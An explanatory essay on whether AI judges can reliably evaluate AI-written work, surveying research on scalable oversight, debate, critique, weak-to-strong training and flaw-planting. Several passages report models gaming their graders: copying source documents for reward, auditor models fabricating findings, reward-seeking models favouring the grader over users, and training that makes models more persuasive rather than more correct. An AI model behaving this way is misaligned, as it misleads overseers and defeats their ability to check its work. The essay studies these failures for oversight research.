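The damage is easy to measure on questions with known answers. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from supplied documents. The reward used easily computed measures of what AI judges look for, such as overlap between the answer and the document. Many of the trained models responded by copying out the document. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the models from the main training set-up averaged 21% accuracy, down from 51% before training, counting only answers that a model stated itself.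 A judge without the correct answers would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful to its source. Adding a penalty on format, a common remedy, raised the rate of copying from 27% to 99%. Models that merely repeated the question kept their accuracy, so some gaming is harmless. Fiction has no answer key for telling harmless gaming from harmful gaming.

The form of the reward makes some difference. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models at Anthropic to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When the researchers scored each investigation separately, the trained investigators made up alarming findings or stated conclusions they had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, though Rosu and Wang also had to include models with no hidden behaviour to limit false alarms.

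A system can also learn a judge's preferences while the model that does the writing stays the same. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) let AI agents request a limited number of scores from a judge with a hidden rubric. The agents submitted instructions for writing, studied the scores and tried again, and the leading models generally did better when they could consult the judge more often. A developer who revises a prompt by hand while watching an AI judge's scores does much the same. People who make AI-judged claims should therefore disclose how often anyone consulted the judge, or a similar one, while building the system.

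The judge has to be recalibrated as training changes the model's writing, because an expert check made before training covers only text that the model no longer writes. Experts need to judge samples from the trained model, ideally alongside expert work. Developers can pause training when the experts' ratings stop rising, even if the judge's are still going up, and add the experts' new verdicts to the judge's examples before continuing.

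### Models that learn to please the grader

A writer can exploit a judge's errors without representing the judge. Reinforcement learning may also produce models that work out what their grader rewards and aim for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

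This matters for AI-judged claims because such a model could adapt to any judge whose preferences it knows or can guess. Suppose it has learned from published research that AI judges reward thoroughness and that novelists value restraint. If it expects an AI judge, it might write a thorough story even if it could write a restrained one. The AI judge would then overestimate how much novelists would like the story, and the model could have written one they would like more. Højmark and colleagues did not test fiction, so this remains a conjecture about writing.

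Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many settings, such as seeking reward. For example, few writing habits would suit stories, peer reviews and medical answers alike, but a model trained on all three could use the strategy of catering to the judge throughout if similar AI judges graded them.

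## Judging work that human experts cannot assess

Premise (5) of the argument for an AI-judged claim is that a judge that is accurate where experts can check it stays accurate where they cannot. This premise matters when someone claims that AI work is better in ways experts cannot see, and when developers must decide whether to rely on AI research that nobody fully understands. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI on work that humans cannot assess unaided.

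### What agreement with experts can show

The usual evidence for an AI judge is that it agrees with experts. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a program that proposes research ideas that existing researchers are unlikely to think of. AI agents investigated some of the ideas and wrote reports, and GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs. To check its judgments, the team recruited 50 people online who had graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Five of them judged each of ten pairs, without knowing which method had produced the ideas. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

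Artiles and colleagues concluded that the judge follows the expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does. Someone might go further and infer that the judge is better than the experts, and a little algebra seems to support this. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, an expert picks it with probability *e*, and the judge picks it with probability *j*. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If all their errors are independent,

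*e*² + (1 − *e*)² = 0.58

*ej* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *j*) = 0.68

These simplify to (2*e* − 1)² = 0.16 and (2*e* − 1)(2*j* − 1) = 0.36. If experts do better than chance, 2*e* − 1 is 0.4, so *e* is 0.7. Then 2*j* − 1 is 0.36/0.4, or 0.9, so *j* is 0.95. The experts would therefore be right 70% of the time and the judge 95%. A majority of five such experts would be right 84% of the time, and the judge would match that majority 80% of the time. This agrees with another of the study's results, in which GPT-5.5 matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

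The calculation can show that a judge is superhuman without an answer key only if the experts and the judge make independent errors. Suppose instead that they all favor the more polished report, with each expert picking it 70% of the time and the judge picking it 95% of the time. The agreement rates are again 58% and 68%, and the judge again matches the majority on about eight pairs in ten. But if the more polished report is the better one only half the time, each expert is right only half the time, and so is the judge. The calculation measures how closely the experts and the judge follow a common criterion, which may be quality or a shared mistake.

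Ten pairs are also too few to estimate the judge's accuracy precisely. The 95% interval for the judge's agreement with experts runs from 54% to 80%. If *e* is 0.7, that range implies an accuracy between 60%, which is worse than the experts, and 125%, which is impossible. The 58% agreement among experts is uncertain too. If one pair split four to one and the dissenter had joined the others, expert agreement would have been 62%, and the estimate of the judge's accuracy would have fallen to 91% or 83%, depending on which side the judge had taken.

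A more basic problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that choosing a judge by its agreement with experts can favor one that imitates experts over one that is more accurate. Suppose most experts are wrong about 10 of 100 pairs. A perfect judge would disagree with the majority on those 10, while a judge that only predicted what experts would say could agree with the majority on all 100.

Measuring how often an AI judge agrees with experts can still expose a bad judge. If nearly every expert prefers one text and can point to the reason, a judge that prefers the other has probably missed something. The list of disagreements is also useful, because the judge can only be better than the experts where it disagrees with them.

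### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

The main reason for optimism about supervising AI that outperforms people is that people can often recognise good work they could not have produced. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has defended this view with everyday examples. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, investigators often catch a fraud with a fraction of the work that went into it, and people can tell that a program is useful without being able to write it. Jan Leike, also an alignment researcher, makes a similar point about code in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are poor at finding every bug in a large program, but they can much more easily check a possible bug that a language model points out.

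John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks these examples are misleading because people mostly delegate work that is easy to check. As a counterexample from computing, he points out that anyone can write a program that obviously stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. He expects alignment work delegated to AI to have similar faults, because the people commissioning it don't know what to look for.

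In response to the computing example, Christiano argued that a buyer can refuse anything whose quality is not evident and ask for a simpler version. An evaluator also does not have to catch every fault, since a meaningful chance of catching each one can make delegation worthwhile. Most importantly, another AI can look for the faults, so the person only has to confirm the ones it reports. He had looked at entries in a contest for code with hidden flaws, and thought that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

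Wentworth answered that people would not notice most cases where checking fails, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. He also cited juries, which are unreliable even though they hear lawyers point out the flaws in each other's arguments. Juries may be unreliable for other reasons, though, such as incomplete evidence. Christiano's better suggestion was to look in fields where the truth eventually comes out. For example, a programmer who says that code has a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody can follow the explanation.

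The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can recognise a fault once someone shows it to them. In fiction, they can check that a character's eyes change colour between chapters, but no test can show that an ending is sentimental. Christiano's advice to reject work whose quality isn't evident would also exclude the stories that the strongest AI-judged claims depend on, those whose merits only an AI judge can detect. His argument supports relying on AI work that people can learn to assess, but it gives no reason to believe in merits they can never recognise.

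### Research that people judge by thinking about it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some research, people try to improve a measured score, such as how well a model predicts text. Some is ordinary science, where people check ideas with experiments and mathematics. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people evaluate by "just thinking about it" and arguing. He includes philosophy, long-range forecasting, and the parts of alignment research that define what an agent is or build an overall case that a system is safe.

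In practice, judging conceptual alignment research depends heavily on taste, though not for the same reason as judging fiction. There is usually a fact about whether an AI system would turn against its developers, but the developers may have to make decisions before they can observe it. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging such work. Philosophers often agree about which papers are good while disagreeing about the answers, so even experts' judgments of quality are not a reliable measure of whether a paper is correct.

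One AI system may soon write this research and another may judge it. If Christiano is right, one model could propose a safety argument, another could find the gap in it, and a person could confirm that the gap is real. But the person may not know enough to ask the right question if Wentworth is right, and the argument may address a different one.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. They are most worried about tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge with systematic errors. When developers train AI systems to win human approval on such tasks, the mistakes that remain are the ones people tend to miss. AI systems may also make mistakes no person would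 think to look for. For example, an AI system might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model being examined that the test is for hidden aims.

Combining the evidence is another such task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. As an invented example, suppose the odds that the model is safe start even and each paper doubles them. The final odds are 1,024 to 1 if the papers are independent, but only 2 to 1 if they all repeat one piece of evidence. An AI judge could assess each paper correctly and still get the overall verdict badly wrong by treating them as independent.

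In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose such an error. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because the error could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He would have AI systems start with alignment research that people can test, including experiments on oversight methods, and then use the results to supervise the conceptual work.

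### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who may know much less than they do. Ideally, the debaters narrow their dispute to a point small enough for the judge to assess. The method works only if the judge is usually right about that point and the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

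Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, from below to somewhat above the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. Talking with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When the researchers asked about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Groups of people who combined their answers in a weighted vote improved the most, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

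The results for AI judges were mixed. In one test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did not significantly improve the results. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which suggest that debate works best when the debaters can quote a document that the judge cannot see. When the judge has the same information, the benefits are less consistent. Someone judging a story already has the whole text, so the evidence that debate helps is weakest for cases like fiction.

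The questions in their new experiments had known answers. Carro and other researchers used subjective questions in a 2025 debate study, but without an agreed answer it is hard to say whether a change of mind is an improvement. A debate about a story may well show the judge something new, but if the debaters still disagree at the end about whether the story's ending is moving, the judge's own taste decides the result.

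### AI-written critiques

Critique is simpler than debate. One model produces an answer, another criticises it, and the judge decides. The judge needs to be able to check the criticism, not just find it convincing.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this with AI judges weaker than the models they assessed. A model proposed and defended a solution to a programming or logic problem, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree. The judge then decided whether the solution was right. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro F1, which averages its performance on "right" and "wrong" verdicts.

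| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes were too small to distinguish from chance. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution less often after a critique, and treated the critique as testimony. In the other three pairings, the main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Leaving out the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

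Elasky and colleagues leave open whether this would work in fields such as creative writing. When a critic says an input will break a program, the judge can run the program on that input, but when a critic calls a metaphor tired, the judge can only reread the sentence. A weaker judge might then accept the criticism because it sounds expert, and this behaviour removed the benefit in two of the pairings.

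People may do the same. In Kim and colleagues' study of papers from *Nature* and related journals, some scientists who rated AI criticisms wrote that they were not experts in the analysis but that the criticism seemed reasonable. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one paper can't establish much, but we would expect this result if a shared critique draws everyone's attention to the same issues.

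### Weak-to-strong training

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different approach in 2023, training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The hope is that the strong model will learn the task the labels represent without copying all their mistakes. If *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after this training, and *c* is its accuracy after training on correct labels, the share of the gap that it recovers is

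(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

If, for example, the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 80%, and the same model trained on correct labels scores 90%, the strong model recovers two-thirds of the gap. The weak supervisor can make mistakes, but they must not follow a pattern that the strong model can easily learn. A capable model can easily learn to prefer the more polished text if the labels consistently do. If human experts share a bias, training on their labels could produce a judge that applies the bias more consistently than they do.

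The formula also requires *c*, so researchers can use it only where they have correct labels. Carlsmith suggests testing models on progressively harder problems. If a model trained on easy physics problems does well on harder ones that people can still check, that is some evidence that it will do well on problems slightly too hard for people to check. Researchers could run a comparable test for fiction by training a judge on ordinary readers' preferences and checking whether its verdicts are closer to trained writers' verdicts than the ordinary readers' are. Success would show that a judge can surpass ordinary readers' taste by experts' standards, but it would still be an extrapolation to conclude that a judge can surpass the experts' own taste.

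### Non-experts with AI help

In a sandwiching experiment, a non-expert supervises a model more capable than they are, and experts who can assess the task check the result afterwards. This puts the non-expert in the position that experts may soon be in. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that researchers measure a method by how much worse the model does under a non-expert's supervision than under an expert's. The method needs non-experts who can ask useful questions and tell when the answers don't make sense. The study applies sandwiching to people with little software experience who direct a model in writing the requirements for a new program. The standard is how well the document reflects what the user wanted, so this is one of the few oversight studies in which taste matters.

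Access to a capable assistant does not by itself make someone a good judge. In the British medical trial, which had a similar structure, people who consulted language models were no better at naming a relevant condition than people who didn't.

Researchers could run a sandwiching experiment on literary style with material they already have. In the study of literary imitations, trained writers chose the prompted models' text much less often than lay readers did. New lay readers could judge the same texts with AI help, without being shown the writers' choices. If their choices came much closer to the writers', the AI would have helped them see what the writers saw.

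Experts could also pool partial knowledge on questions that none of them can answer alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who cannot give the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. Their judgments can be used to estimate an AI's accuracy. In a simplified version, each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the AI is wrong, the expert will rule out its answer one time in three. If experts rule out the AI's answer on 10% of questions, it is therefore wrong on about 30% and right on about 70%. The method requires options that are definitely wrong, so it cannot be used to compare two competent short stories.

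These methods are still largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. Nearly all the numerical results come from questions with known answers. Such questions are a reasonable place to start, but results on them provide little evidence about judging work whose quality is partly a matter of taste.

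### How easily AI can persuade its judges

All these methods leave some decision to a person or a weaker model, and the AI may be able to influence that decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed participants' ratings, compared with a neutral conversation, and how much more AI changed them.

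| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped to choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, listeners could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised an average of 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

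AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and messages of about 55 words, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners could also barely detect falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had made things up.

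The listeners were members of the public discussing politics, so the results may not apply fully to a novelist comparing two stories. They still give reason to distrust an expert's verdict made just after reading an AI judge's explanation. A debate offers some protection because the other side is equally persuasive, and the short turns in Carro and colleagues' debates may also have helped. Someone who hears only from the AI judge has neither an opposing side nor short turns to protect them.

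Training could make this worse by teaching models to persuade their evaluators. In 2024, Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win human approval, on two tasks: answering questions about long stories and writing programs. They reported that it made models better at convincing people but not better at the tasks.

Other researchers later examined the code and disputed the result. In the story task, the software had cut each story to 482 tokens, usually too little to answer the question, and the model that supplied the reward did not see the story. When the critics repeated the experiment, the trained model nearly always chose the answer in the same position. They then restored the missing text and used a newer model that reasoned in writing, and accuracy rose along with the reward. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information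 was realistic, because people don't have time to check a long document.

The critics repeated only one of the experiments, without human evaluators. When they removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower. Even then, the model did not gain reward at the expense of accuracy, so the newer model or its written reasoning may explain part of the difference. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original result is poor evidence about ordinary training, where evaluators can see the relevant material. It is more relevant to work that experts cannot assess, because there evaluators lack what they need to tell a good answer from a convincing one.

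### Planting flaws

Some tests of a judge require only that the researchers know something the judge does not. The simplest is to plant a flaw and see whether the judge finds it. Carlsmith proposes writing subtly bad philosophical arguments, finding people who cannot spot the mistakes, and testing whether they can with AI help. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a similar test by the organisers of a major AI conference, who inserted errors into papers, ran their AI reviewer on them, and had an AI judge decide whether each review identified the error. The judge had an easier job than the reviewer because the researchers already knew what the errors were.

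Researchers can also plant errors in a judge's own verdicts to test the people supervising it. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI that judged teaching videos, whose quality is partly a matter of taste. Experts provided some useful supervision, catching 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objecting to 10% of the correct verdicts. They rarely changed their own ratings of the videos, whether the AI was right (17% of ratings) or wrong (21%).

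The share of planted flaws that reviewers find can give a rough estimate of how many genuine flaws they miss. If reviewers find 44% of planted flaws and 11 genuine ones, there may be about 25 genuine flaws in all (11/0.44). This assumes that genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. An AI system's most troubling mistakes may be of a kind nobody thought to plant, and then the estimate will be too low.

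Genuine errors that authors have confirmed are a more realistic test. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a 2025 collection of 91 such errors from 83 published papers. No model tested found more than 21.1% of them, and at most 6.1% of the errors that any model reported were on the list. Newer models may do much better, but finding errors is a different task from ranking two works that have no obvious errors.

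### Waiting for the outcome

Researchers can also test a judge by checking its predictions against later events. Artiles and colleagues did this with the program that scored research ideas, but not with GPT-5.5. They rebuilt the program using only papers from before 2025, had it rank more than 1.1 million combinations of three research concepts, and compared the top 10,000 with papers published in 2025. The top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared that year, while about 21 would be expected by chance.

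Most of these successes were combinations that researchers had already used. Only 29 were new, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to how unlikely existing researchers were to think of a combination raised the number to 40. The program can therefore predict where a field will go next, but it is worse at predicting surprises. A published combination is also not necessarily a good idea.

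Comparing an AI judge's and experts' predictions with actual outcomes is more informative than measuring how often the two agree, because the outcomes can show that the experts were wrong. Only the cases where they disagree can show which is better. Suppose an AI judge and a panel of experts predict which of two proposed experiments will succeed in each of 200 pairs, and they disagree on 40. If the judge is right about 28 of the 40, its success rate on those cases is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 84%. That would be evidence that the judge is better than the panel at this task, even if nobody understood why.

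For conceptual research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ended. Carlsmith suggests forecasts of recent events for the same reason. A judge that did well on such questions would deserve more trust on similar ones that remain open. People would still have to decide how similar the questions are, and they could do that only by thinking it through.

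### Explanations that change experts' minds for good

If an AI judge detects a merit that experts have missed, it may be able to point it out to them. Researchers could record the experts' verdicts on unattributed texts, give them the judge's explanation wherever its verdict differs from theirs, and ask them to reread the texts. An expert who then comes to prefer the judge's choice has seen the merit firsthand, so this evidence should satisfy even someone who thinks aesthetic judgments cannot be accepted on another's word.

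To control for the AI's persuasiveness, experts who already agreed with the judge should read an equally skilful case for the opposite verdict. Suppose 30% of the experts who disagreed with the judge change sides after reading its case, and 25% of those who agreed with it change sides after reading the opposing case. At most, the five-point difference could be due to the merits of the texts.

The researchers should then wait several months and ask the experts for another verdict without showing them the explanation again. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners five to ten months later, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the change in the experts' verdict lasted, that would be better evidence that they had learned to see something in the text, particularly if they also began to notice the same quality in new texts.

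This test can identify an AI judge that is ahead of the experts, but only by enabling them to assess its verdict. If an expert can't see a claimed merit, the test doesn't show whether the merit is absent or no explanation could make it visible to a human reader.
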